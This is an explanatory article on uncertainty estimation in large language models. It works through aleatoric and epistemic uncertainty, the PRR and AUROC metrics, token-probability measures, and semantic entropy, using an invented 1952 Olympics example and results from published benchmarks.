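# Uncertainty estimation in large language models: aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, on familiar and unfamiliar questions

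## Two kinds of uncertainty and how an uncertainty measure is scored

Uncertainty estimation for large language models is the study of methods that give a model's answer a number showing how far a reader can trust it. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Its wrong answers tend to be as fluent as its right ones, so a reader can't easily tell them apart from the text alone. In the usual remedy, described by Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, a program computes a confidence score for the answer and replaces the answer with "I do not know" if the score is below a threshold. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, add the option of passing the question to a human operator,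 which matters most where errors have serious consequences, as in healthcare.

An uncertainty measure is a rule that gives each answer such a number, which by convention is higher when the answer deserves less trust. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that language generation has no universally accepted formal definition of uncertainty, and that different measures may approximate different properties of the same model.

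### How a model gives an answer a probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a part of a word or a single character. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For a question *x* and an answer *y* of *L* tokens:

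P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × … × P(*y*_L | *y*₁ … *y*_L₋₁, *x*)

If the model gives the first token probability 0.8 and the second token, given the first, probability 0.5, the two-token answer has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Every factor is at most 1, so long answers tend to have small probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35.

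A program uses these probabilities to choose each token of the answer. It can take the most probable token at every step, which yields the same answer on every run. It can also draw each token at random in proportion to its probability. Researchers call this sampling, and it yields different answers to the same question on different runs.

An invented example will serve for the rest of the discussion. Asked which city hosted the 1952 Summer Olympics, a model gives these probabilities to complete answers:

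| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Helsinki" | 0.40 |
| "In Helsinki" | 0.20 |
| "It was Helsinki" | 0.10 |
| "Stockholm" | 0.20 |
| "Oslo" | 0.10 |

The right answer is Helsinki. Three wordings of it have a total probability of 0.70, and two wrong cities have the remaining 0.30. On average, seven of ten sampled answers would name Helsinki. Some uncertainty measures score each answer separately, so "Helsinki" and "Stockholm" get different numbers. Others measure the spread over all the answers to a question, so both get the same number.

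Entropy is the standard measure of how widely probability is spread across answers. It equals the sum of each answer's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and, for a fixed number of answers, largest when all are equally probable. Two equally probable answers have an entropy of 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

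For real models, the sum has too many terms to compute in full, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different sequences of five tokens. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020), a study of machine translation and speech recognition, therefore estimates entropy from samples. In the simplest version, the program draws several outputs, takes the negative logarithm of each one's probability, divides it by the output's length so that long and short outputs are comparable, and averages the results.

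### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A model's answers can vary for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, and more knowledge would not remove it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where the best a model can do is give heads a probability of 50 per cent, even with more training data or context. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more training data or a better model could reduce it. Most later work cites *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) as the introduction to this distinction. Malinin and Gales call the two kinds "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty".

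For language models, Xia and colleagues trace aleatoric uncertainty to vague or context-dependent prompts and to questions with several valid answers. They trace epistemic uncertainty to unfamiliar concepts and to material that is scarce in the training data. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, whereas a gap in knowledge calls for looking the fact up or handing the matter to someone else. A single score that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't show which remedy is needed.

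The usual way to put the distinction into numbers needs several models. An ensemble is a set of models that all fit the same training data but differ in their parameters, for instance because each started training from a different random point. The idea is that where the data pin an answer down, the models will agree on it, and where the data leave it open, they will fill the gap differently. Averaging the models' probabilities gives one combined distribution, and the entropy of that combined distribution is the total uncertainty. It splits exactly into two terms:

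total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

The expected entropy is the average of the entropies of each model's own distribution. It measures how uncertain the models' individual predictions are, so it counts as aleatoric. The mutual information is the total uncertainty minus the expected entropy. It equals the average reduction in uncertainty about an answer from learning which model produced it. It is zero when all the models give the same probabilities and rises as their probabilities diverge, so it counts as epistemic.

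The table illustrates the split with two models and two possible answers, A and B. It gives each model's probability for each answer, followed by the three entropies in nats.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
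| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

When both models give (0.5, 0.5), each is undecided and they agree, so all 0.69 nats are aleatoric. When one model is sure of A and the other is sure of B, the uncertainty comes entirely from their disagreement, so all 0.69 nats are epistemic. The combined distribution is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so the rows can't be told apart from it alone. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) states the general rule that the entropy of the averaged prediction is high both for ambiguous inputs and for gaps in knowledge, and cannot separate them by itself.

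In the last row of the table, the models prefer opposite answers, yet the epistemic term is only 0.020. Low mutual information therefore does not mean that the models favour the same answer. Gillis and Trappenberg report a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty when the models' distributions are diffuse but distinct. One could reply that a gap between 0.6 and 0.4 is a small disagreement, so the value should be small.

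A larger obstacle is that a deployed language model is normally a single model with one fixed set of parameters. Lin and colleagues explain that with a single model there is no disagreement to measure, so the mutual information is zero and the formula assigns all of the entropy to the aleatoric term, including whatever part reflects missing knowledge. In the Olympics example, the formula would wrongly count the 0.30 probability on Stockholm and Oslo as aleatoric. This uncertainty is epistemic by definition, because historical records settle which city hosted the Games and a better model would not put that probability there. The spread over the three wordings of "Helsinki" does fit the definition of aleatoric uncertainty, because all three are right and no further fact about the Olympics would favour one of them. This spread is harmless, and Vashurin and colleagues advise that a measure should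 usually ignore such differences of wording. Researchers have tried various substitutes for an ensemble to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

The definitions are less settled than the formula suggests. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), which argues against relying on the distinction for conversational systems, considers a case like the second row of the table, where only two models remain possible and they contradict each other completely. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between the possible models, but close to zero if it means the number of models that still fit the data, since only two do. Under a third definition, distance from the training data, the case cannot be decided without knowing how much training data lay near the question. The entropy formula uses the first definition, while the density-based measures used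 with language models derive from the third. Two measures labelled "epistemic" can therefore give different results for the same question even when both are computed correctly.

The boundary of aleatoric uncertainty is also unclear. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, more data will not remove the resulting error, which suggests it is aleatoric, but a more flexible model would remove it, which suggests it is epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues find both usages in the literature. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the split is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. In conversation, the boundary can also move from one message to the next. If the Olympics question omits the word "Summer", Oslo becomes another correct answer because it hosted the 1952 Winter Games. Further training on Olympic history would not resolve that ambiguity, but asking the user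 which Games they meant would.

It seems best to treat aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as descriptions of where an error comes from. The two terms are useful for designing questions and interpreting results, but they are not quantities that can be measured directly from a single model's output.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Experiments on uncertainty measures also distinguish in-distribution (ID) questions, which resemble the data used to train the model or fit the measure, from out-of-distribution (OOD) questions, which do not. Whether a question is ID or OOD depends on which data serve as the reference. For example, if a researcher fits a measure on 1,000 trivia questions and then applies it to an algebra problem, the problem is OOD for the measure, although the language model has probably trained on a great deal of algebra.

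It is hard to tell whether a question is familiar to the model itself. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, observe that the training data of language models are either unknown or too vast to search, so nobody can realistically confirm that they lack a given piece of knowledge. One way around this is to write questions that must be unfamiliar, such as questions about an entity that somebody invented after the model's training ended.

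Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can each occur on both ID and OOD questions. Epistemic uncertainty should still be highest on OOD questions, because training data constrain a model least where they are absent.

A model may not know the answer to a familiar kind of question. "Who was mayor of this small town in 1952?" has the same form as many trivia questions, but the name may have appeared in the training data once or not at all. Lin and colleagues cite a theorem by Kalai and Vempala on facts that appear only once in training. It shows that a model whose probabilities match its training text must produce false statements about facts of this type at some minimum rate, and the share of such facts sets the minimum. Because these facts are in the training data, questions about them are in-distribution by any reasonable reading, but the errors still come from epistemic uncertainty.

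An unfamiliar question can be ambiguous, such as which actor gave the best performance in a film released after the model was trained. The uncertainty is partly epistemic, because the model lacks the relevant facts, and partly aleatoric, because several answers would be defensible even if it had every fact about the film. An unfamiliar question can also be easy. For example, a model can correctly add two numbers that never occurred together in its training text.

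Evidence from outside language modelling also supports this. Kirchhof and colleagues report experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, who computed aleatoric and epistemic estimates with a wide range of methods. The two sets of estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they put the inputs in nearly the same order. The aleatoric estimates were about as good at flagging out-of-distribution inputs as the epistemic ones. The clearest example comes from an ensemble of image classifiers, and the figures may not carry over to language models. Still, the result suggests that high values on unfamiliar questions are not enough to show that a measure captures epistemic uncertainty.

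### Scoring a measure: PRR and AUROC

To test an uncertainty measure, a researcher needs a set of questions, a model's answers to them, the measure's number for each answer, and a quality metric, which is a rule for grading the answers. Grades may be just 1 for right and 0 for wrong, or may include values in between, and changing the quality metric can change which measure scores best. The researcher then checks whether high uncertainty goes with low quality. The uncertainty can't be checked against an independently known true value because none is available, as Agnimo and colleagues say of their own evaluation. The test also doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from ambiguity or from ignorance.

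The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much a user gains by discarding the most uncertain answers. For example, four answers, ordered from most to least certain, might have quality 1, 0, 1, 0. Their average quality is 0.5, and rejecting the most uncertain answer raises it to 0.667. Rejection continues in this order until one answer is left, and the four average qualities are then averaged. The same procedure also scores the oracle, an ideal ordering that puts the best answers first (1, 1, 0, 0), and random rejection, which on average leaves quality unchanged.

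| Answers kept | Measure | Oracle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.500 |

PRR is the measure's gain over random as a share of the oracle's gain over random:

PRR = (0.667 − 0.500) / (0.792 − 0.500) = 0.57

The measure thus achieves 57 per cent of the best possible improvement. A PRR of 1 means the measure does as well as the oracle, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A PRR below 0 is worse than chance, because the measure discards good answers before bad ones. Papers usually describe the average over numbers of answers kept as the area under a curve, which it becomes when the test set is large.

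PRR subtracts the random figure and divides by the oracle's gain so that a measure does not look good merely because the model answers most questions correctly. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) accordingly describes PRR as an assessment of the uncertainty scores that does not depend on the model's performance. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses PRR as its main metric because it remains reliable when the numbers of right and wrong answers are very unequal.

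The other common score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a right one, with ties counted as half. For a small example, we can compute it by counting pairs. Of the four answers, ranked from least to most uncertain, the first and third are right and the second and fourth are wrong, which makes four pairs of a wrong answer with a right one. The fourth answer is more uncertain than both right answers. The second is more uncertain than the first but less uncertain than the third. Three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.75. Random uncertainty scores would give 0.5 on average.

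PRR and AUROC often agree, but they weight errors differently. The orderings 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0, again from most to least certain, both have an AUROC of 0.5, but their PRRs are 0.29 and −0.29. The most certain answer stays in the set at every stage of rejection, so PRR penalizes an error there heavily, while AUROC counts every misordered pair equally. PRR is therefore more relevant for a user who intends to keep only the most certain answers.

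PRR can use graded quality scores directly, whereas AUROC requires every answer to be either right or wrong. A researcher with graded scores therefore has to choose a cut-off to compute AUROC, and Vashurin and colleagues say this choice has been quite arbitrary in the literature. Suppose the four answers had quality 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5 they become 1, 0, 1, 0 and AUROC is 0.75, as before. With a cut-off of 0.3 only the last answer counts as wrong, and AUROC is 1. For long answers, Agnimo and colleagues count a factual score below 0.5 as an error when they compute AUROC and keep the full score for PRR.

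PRR values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same range of rejection rates. Agnimo and colleagues let the rate run from 0 to 1. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 0.5, on the ground that few real applications could discard more than half their answers. In the worked example, stopping at 0.5 means averaging only over four, three and two answers kept. The measure then averages 0.556 against 0.722 for the oracle, and PRR drops from 0.57 to 0.25, even though the answers and the measure are the same. With only four answers, the example exaggerates the effect.

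### Ranking answers is not the same as giving probabilities

Both scores depend only on how a measure ranks the answers, whereas calibration depends on the values it assigns them. A confidence score is calibrated if 70 per cent of the answers given a confidence of 0.7 are right, and likewise for every other value.

A measure can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. If each of the four answers has a confidence of 0.5, the scores are perfectly calibrated, because half of the answers are right, but they are useless for choosing between answers. Lin and colleagues make the same point about any constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy. If answers with quality 1, 1, 0 and 0 instead have confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the ranking is perfect, and AUROC and PRR are both 1. However, the average confidence is 0.975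 when only half of the answers are right, and a user who took the scores literally would trust all four.

Many uncertainty measures, such as entropy in nats, do not produce probabilities. Comparing measures by how well they rank answers is therefore sensible, because it works for scores in different units. However, a good PRR does not justify showing users the raw score as a likelihood of error. Vashurin and colleagues convert the scores in a separate step, using a held-out set of graded answers to fit a curve in which expected quality falls as the raw uncertainty score rises. This gives users an interpretable number and keeps the answers in the same order. They also try a cruder method that sorts the scores into bins, and warn that it can change the order and hence the ranking performance. Any such conversion holds for questions like those in the held-out set, and it may mislead on unfamiliar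 ones.

The mix of questions also affects the ranking scores. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 familiar questions and 20 of 100 unfamiliar ones, and an uncertainty measure gives 0 to every familiar question and 1 to every unfamiliar one. Within each group, the measure does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. On all 200 questions together, its AUROC is 0.80, because most of the wrong answers are in the unfamiliar group and most of the right ones are in the familiar group. Reporting only the pooled figure would make the measure look respectable, although it only separates familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. That is enough for some uses, such as refusing every question on subjects the model was never meant to handle, but it would not help a user decide which of ten ordinary trivia answers to double-check.

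## Token probabilities tested on knowledge and reasoning questions

The simplest uncertainty measures use only the probabilities that a model computes anyway while it writes an answer. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced a software library of uncertainty measures, gives formulas for the four most common ones. For a question *x* and an answer *y* of *L* tokens:

Maximum sequence probability = 1 − P(*y* | *x*)

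Perplexity = exp( −(1/*L*) ln P(*y* | *x*) )

Mean token entropy = (1/*L*) (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_L), where H_l is the entropy of the model's distribution over its vocabulary at step *l*

Monte Carlo sequence entropy = −(1/*K*) (ln P(*y*⁽¹⁾ | *x*) + … + ln P(*y*⁽ᴷ⁾ | *x*)), where *y*⁽¹⁾ to *y*⁽ᴷ⁾ are *K* sampled answers

Despite its name, maximum sequence probability is one minus the answer's probability, so it rises as the answer becomes less likely. Many researchers use the negative log-likelihood, −ln P(*y* | *x*), which ranks answers in the same order.

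The four measures need different things from the model:

| Measure | Answers needed | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | One | Chosen tokens only |
| Perplexity | One | Chosen tokens only |
| Mean token entropy | One | Whole vocabulary at each step |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | Many samples | Chosen tokens only |

The last measure takes a lot of compute because it requires sampling several answers to the same question. Mean token entropy takes little compute, but it needs the full distribution over the vocabulary, which online services often don't provide.

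### The four measures on the Olympics example

In the example from the previous section, the model gave "Helsinki" a probability of 0.40, two longer wordings of it 0.20 and 0.10, "Stockholm" 0.20 and "Oslo" 0.10. Suppose each city name is two tokens long and every other word is one token. The five answers begin with different tokens, so the first token determines the rest. The entropy is therefore 1.47 nats at the first step and zero at every later step.

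| Answer | Tokens | Negative log-likelihood | Perplexity | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Helsinki" | 2 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.74 |
| "In Helsinki" | 3 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 0.49 |
| "It was Helsinki" | 4 | 2.30 | 1.78 | 0.37 |
| "Stockholm" | 2 | 1.61 | 2.24 | 0.74 |
| "Oslo" | 2 | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.74 |

Perplexity depends only on an answer's total probability and its length. "Helsinki" would also have a perplexity of 1.58 if its two tokens had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, since their product is again 0.40. A perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.5.

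"In Helsinki" and "Stockholm" have the same negative log-likelihood because the model gives them equal probability, although only one of them is right. Their perplexities differ, but only because "In Helsinki" has more tokens. Mean token entropy is the same for all three bare city names because it depends on the model's probability distribution at each step, not on which token the model produced.

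Monte Carlo sequence entropy gives one number for the whole question. The exact entropy over all five strings is 1.47 nats, but an estimate from a small sample can differ considerably. Five samples with "Helsinki" three times, "In Helsinki" once and "Stockholm" once give an estimate of 1.19. If each of the five strings appears once, the estimate is 1.75.

These differences also appear in real models. In one experiment, *LM-Polygraph* used the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna and graded answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference answer. On CoQA, a set of questions with very short answers about a passage, maximum sequence probability had a PRR of 0.35 and Monte Carlo sequence entropy 0.33, while perplexity had 0.11 and mean token entropy 0.10. The order was reversed in German-to-English translation, where mean token entropy had 0.44 and perplexity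 0.41, while maximum sequence probability and Monte Carlo sequence entropy both had 0.32. A result for one token-probability measure may therefore not hold for the others.

### Entropy on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects

Multiple-choice questions avoid most complications of wording and length because the model only has to name an option. In *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) used this format to test whether entropy predicts errors equally well across subjects. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam-style questions, most with ten options, in 14 categories. They tested Phi-4, Mistral-Small-24B, and Qwen models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters.

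Each model replied with an option number of one or two tokens, and the researchers computed the entropy of its distribution over the whole vocabulary at that point. They then calculated AUROC by subject and by type of question. A selection of their results:

| Questions | Phi-4 | Qwen 72B | Qwen 1.5B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
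| History | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| No complex reasoning needed | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Complex reasoning needed | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| All questions | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

For Phi-4, entropy was a fair predictor of errors in biology (0.73) and hardly better than chance in mathematics (0.55). Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy mainly reveals missing knowledge and works less well where the answer depends on reasoning. This is plausible because a model that wasn't trained on a fact has little basis for favoring one option, so its probability spreads out. A model that makes a calculation error may still reach a definite result and put most of its probability on the wrong option.

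Their own figures give this explanation only modest support. They had a larger model, Mistral-Large, judge whether each question needed complex reasoning with several steps. It labelled about 90 per cent of the engineering questions and about half of the philosophy questions as needing it. Across all subjects, AUROC for Phi-4 was 0.59 on questions labelled as not needing complex reasoning and 0.56 on the rest. This difference of 0.03 is far too small to account for the gap of 0.18 between biology and mathematics. But it has the same sign for all four models, and mistakes in the labels would tend to shrink it, so reasoning may well have a real effect. The order of the subjects, however, doesn't fit the explanation neatly. Phi-4's entropy predicted errors better in physics than in history, and in law it was no better than chance.

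The choice of model made at least as much difference as the subject. Qwen 72B had an AUROC of 0.73 in mathematics, the same as Phi-4 in biology. Mistral had 0.44 in physics, chemistry and engineering, so its wrong answers tended to have slightly lower entropy than its right ones. The often-quoted AUROCs of 0.73 for biology and 0.55 for mathematics therefore apply to Phi-4 and not to models in general. The answer format also matters. The models gave only an option number, with no written working, and Sychev and colleagues suggest that entropy might predict errors better after a model has worked through some reasoning steps.

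All four models were overconfident, particularly where their entropy was lowest. The smallest, Qwen 1.5B, was the best calibrated, but entropy ranked Qwen 72B's answers more accurately. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) had already reported the same pattern in chat models answering multiple-choice questions.

Vashurin and colleagues found a similar contrast between knowledge and reasoning with different models. On MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, maximum sequence probability was the best measure for one of their two models and the second best for the other. On GSM8k, a set of school math problems, it did much worse than the best methods. However, the reference answers average 3 tokens on MMLU and 129 on GSM8k, so the two datasets differ in answer length as well as question type. Across all their tasks, the PRR of maximum sequence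 probability fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for outputs of more than 210 characters. The weak result on GSM8k may therefore be due as much to long answers as to reasoning.

### The case for scoring only the most likely answer

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argued that the probability of a single answer and sequence entropy are equally well justified in theory as measures of uncertainty. Researchers have often treated the first as a crude baseline and the second as the proper measure.

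Their argument starts from scoring rules, which penalize a probability forecast depending on what then happens. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating the true probabilities. One can turn a scoring rule into an uncertainty measure by drawing many answers at random from the model and averaging the penalties its distribution receives for them.

- Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the drawn answer. The average penalty is the entropy, 1.47 nats in the Olympics example.
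- Under the zero-one score, the penalty is 0 if the drawn answer is the model's most likely one and 1 otherwise. The average penalty is one minus the probability of the most likely answer, here 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

The second result is maximum sequence probability, applied to the most likely answer. The negative logarithm of this probability, 0.92 nats for "Helsinki", is called min-entropy in information theory and never exceeds the ordinary entropy. The theory of scoring rules does not favour the logarithmic score over the zero-one score, so the choice between them has to rest on practical grounds.

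In practice, the maximum probability is easier to estimate from samples than the entropy. In the Olympics example, six random samples have a 95 per cent chance of including "Helsinki" at least once. Estimating the entropy to within 0.1 nats with the same confidence takes about 100 samples, and with ten samples the typical error is about 0.16 nats. Aichberger and colleagues prove more generally that the number of samples that is enough to find the maximum depends on how much probability lies on the best answers, whereas their bound for entropy grows with the square of the range of log-probabilities, including those of very unlikely answers.

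G-NLL doesn't require sampling. It is the negative log-likelihood of the answer the model writes under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most likely answer. Suppose one first token has probability 0.6 but leads to ten equally likely continuations, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. Greedy decoding takes the first and ends with an answer of probability 0.06, although an answer of probability 0.40 was available. In simulations with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers of four tokens, where the highest answer probability could be computed, greedy decoding usually came close to it.

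The main experiment compared G-NLL with five entropy measures, each computed from ten samples. Three of these measures group answers by meaning, as explained in the next section. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) and SVAMP (elementary arithmetic problems). Six models from the Llama 3.1 and Falcon Mamba families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered them in short phrases and in full sentences.

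Averaged over all settings, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.721, while the sampling measures ranged from 0.677 for plain sequence entropy to 0.707 for the best meaning-based measure. G-NLL was best in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer style and grading method, but its lead was statistically significant in only five. For full sentences its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.65, so the probability of a whole sentence gave little information about errors. Dividing by length lowered the AUROC in all 18 combinations. Aichberger and colleagues explain that most tokens in a sentence are highly probable, so averaging dilutes the few improbable ones that signal uncertainty.

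For short answers graded by a judge model, the AUROC of G-NLL averaged over the six models was 0.76 on the arithmetic problems, against 0.72 and 0.68 on the knowledge questions of TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The arithmetic set has just over 300 problems, which is small, but the AUROC was higher on it than on TriviaQA for every model. Token probabilities can evidently predict errors in arithmetic when the problems are easy and the answers short. Together with the figures for Qwen 72B, this makes it unlikely that the measure fails on questions simply because they are mathematical. The difficulty of the problems, the model and the length of the answer all seem to affect how well it works.

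This comparison dates from December 2024 and used models of that period, so it is not a current ranking. A benchmark published some months earlier by Vashurin and colleagues independently tested essentially the same measure and supports a narrower version of the claim. They call maximum sequence probability a strong baseline that studies should include, but they prefer methods based on several samples for long answers. The margin of 0.014 in average AUROC is perhaps less important than the computation saved, since using one answer worked at least as well as using ten.

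### Confident errors and harmless variation

All four measures respond to spread in the model's output distribution, whether it comes from a missing fact, an ambiguous question or a choice between several wordings. The more valid answers a question has, the less probability is left for each. Aichberger and colleagues call the quantity behind G-NLL aleatoric only because they leave out the term for disagreement between possible models, which is too hard to compute. Like the entropy of any single model, the quantity still includes spread from missing knowledge.

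The measures fail in the opposite direction when a model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. Suppose it gave "Stockholm" a probability of 0.97. The negative log-likelihood would be 0.03 nats, far below the 0.92 of the correct "Helsinki" in the original example, so a program that rejected uncertain answers would discard Helsinki before Stockholm. More samples would not help, because nearly all of them would be "Stockholm". Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that low uncertainty does not guarantee a correct answer, particularly where the training data are consistent but inaccurate. Such an error is epistemic, but the token probabilities do not reveal it.

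Wording causes the reverse mistake. In the example, the model gives Helsinki a total probability of 0.70. If it always used the single word "Helsinki", the negative log-likelihood would be 0.36 nats. With the three wordings, the most likely one has a negative log-likelihood of 0.92, and if the model divided the same 0.70 equally among seven wordings, each would have 2.30. The model would name the right city equally often in all three cases.

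Rephrasing can't explain the weak results on MMLU-Pro, where the answer is an option number and there is almost no room for it. It does matter when a model answers in its own words, and G-NLL doesn't account for it. One could score the most likely meaning instead of the most likely string, but Aichberger and colleagues point out that this again requires several samples, which loses the main advantage of G-NLL.

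## Semantic consistency and the semantic entropy experiments

Semantic-consistency measures score meanings instead of strings. They sample several answers to a question, determine which ones mean the same thing, and assign the question a high uncertainty if the answers differ in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the best-known of these measures, semantic entropy.

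### How semantic entropy works

1. The program samples several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. A natural-language-inference (NLI) model compares the answers in pairs. This is a smaller network that classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The program first attaches the question to each answer, because "Helsinki" on its own is not a statement and can't entail anything.
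3. Answers that entail each other in both directions go into the same group.
4. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
5. It computes the entropy over the groups *c*₁ to *c*_K:

Semantic entropy = −( P(*c*₁ | *x*) ln P(*c*₁ | *x*) + … + P(*c*_K | *x*) ln P(*c*_K | *x*) )

Step 3 requires entailment in both directions because one answer can be more specific than another. "Helsinki, in July" entails "Helsinki", but not the reverse, so the two answers go into separate groups.

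In the Olympics example, the three wordings of "Helsinki" form one group with probability 0.70, while "Stockholm" has 0.20 and "Oslo" 0.10. The entropy falls from 1.47 nats over the five strings to 0.80 over the three groups. The remaining entropy reflects uncertainty about the city, not the wording.

In practice, a program must estimate the group probabilities from the answers it sampled, and the result depends on the method. As printed, the estimate in Kuhn and colleagues averages −ln P over the groups with equal weight, which gives 1.42 nats in the example because the unlikely answer Oslo counts as much as Helsinki. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) weights each group by its probability, as the definition requires. It also replaces each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities,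 to keep long answers comparable with short ones. The Helsinki group then adds up to 1.78, which is too large for a probability, so the paper rescales the groups to a total of 1. In the example, the group probabilities become 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12, and the semantic entropy is 0.81 nats.

Their discrete variant is simpler and uses no token probabilities. It uses each group's share of the samples as that group's probability, so ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 give 0.80 nats again. In their experiments, it performed about as well as the full version.

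### Graph measures and lexical similarity

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either equivalent or different. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, point out that meanings can also partly overlap. For example, a model asked which city had Zeus as its patron god might answer "Olympia" or "Greece". They therefore scored the similarity of each pair of answers from 0 to 1, for example by averaging an NLI model's probabilities that each answer entails the other. These scores define a network in which more similar answers have stronger links.

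The simplest measure they tested is the number of semantic sets, which Kuhn and colleagues had already used. It counts the groups from step 3 and ignores their sizes. The other three use the similarities directly.

The degree of an answer is the sum of its similarities to all *m* sampled answers, including 1 for itself. The degree score for the question is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

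Degree score = 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_m) / *m*²

Suppose ten samples contain seven Helsinki answers, two Stockholm answers and one Oslo answer, with similarity 1 inside a group and 0 between groups. Each answer's degree is then the size of its group, so the degrees add up to 7×7 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 54, and the score is 1 − 54/100 = 0.46. Unlike semantic entropy, this method also gives a confidence for each answer, its degree divided by ten, which is 0.7 for Helsinki, 0.2 for Stockholm and 0.1 for Oslo.

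The eigenvalue score is a count of meanings that allows for fractions. It uses the normalized graph Laplacian, a matrix computed from the similarities *W* and the degrees *D*:

*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *W* *D*^(−1/2)

Eigenvalue score = max(0, 1 − λ₁) + … + max(0, 1 − λ_m), where λ₁ to λ_m are the eigenvalues of *L*

By a standard theorem, *L* has one eigenvalue of zero for each disconnected group in the network. In the example, three eigenvalues are 0 and the other seven are 1, so the score is 3. When answers are partly similar, the score falls between whole numbers. Two answers with similarity *s* have a score of 2/(1 + *s*), which is 2 for unrelated answers, 1 for equivalent ones and 1.33 when *s* is 0.5.

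Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates to place each answer at a point in space. An answer's distance from the average position is its individual uncertainty. With three coordinates, each Helsinki answer lies 0.21 from the average position, each Stockholm answer 0.63 and the Oslo answer 0.95. The score for the question is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, here 1.41.

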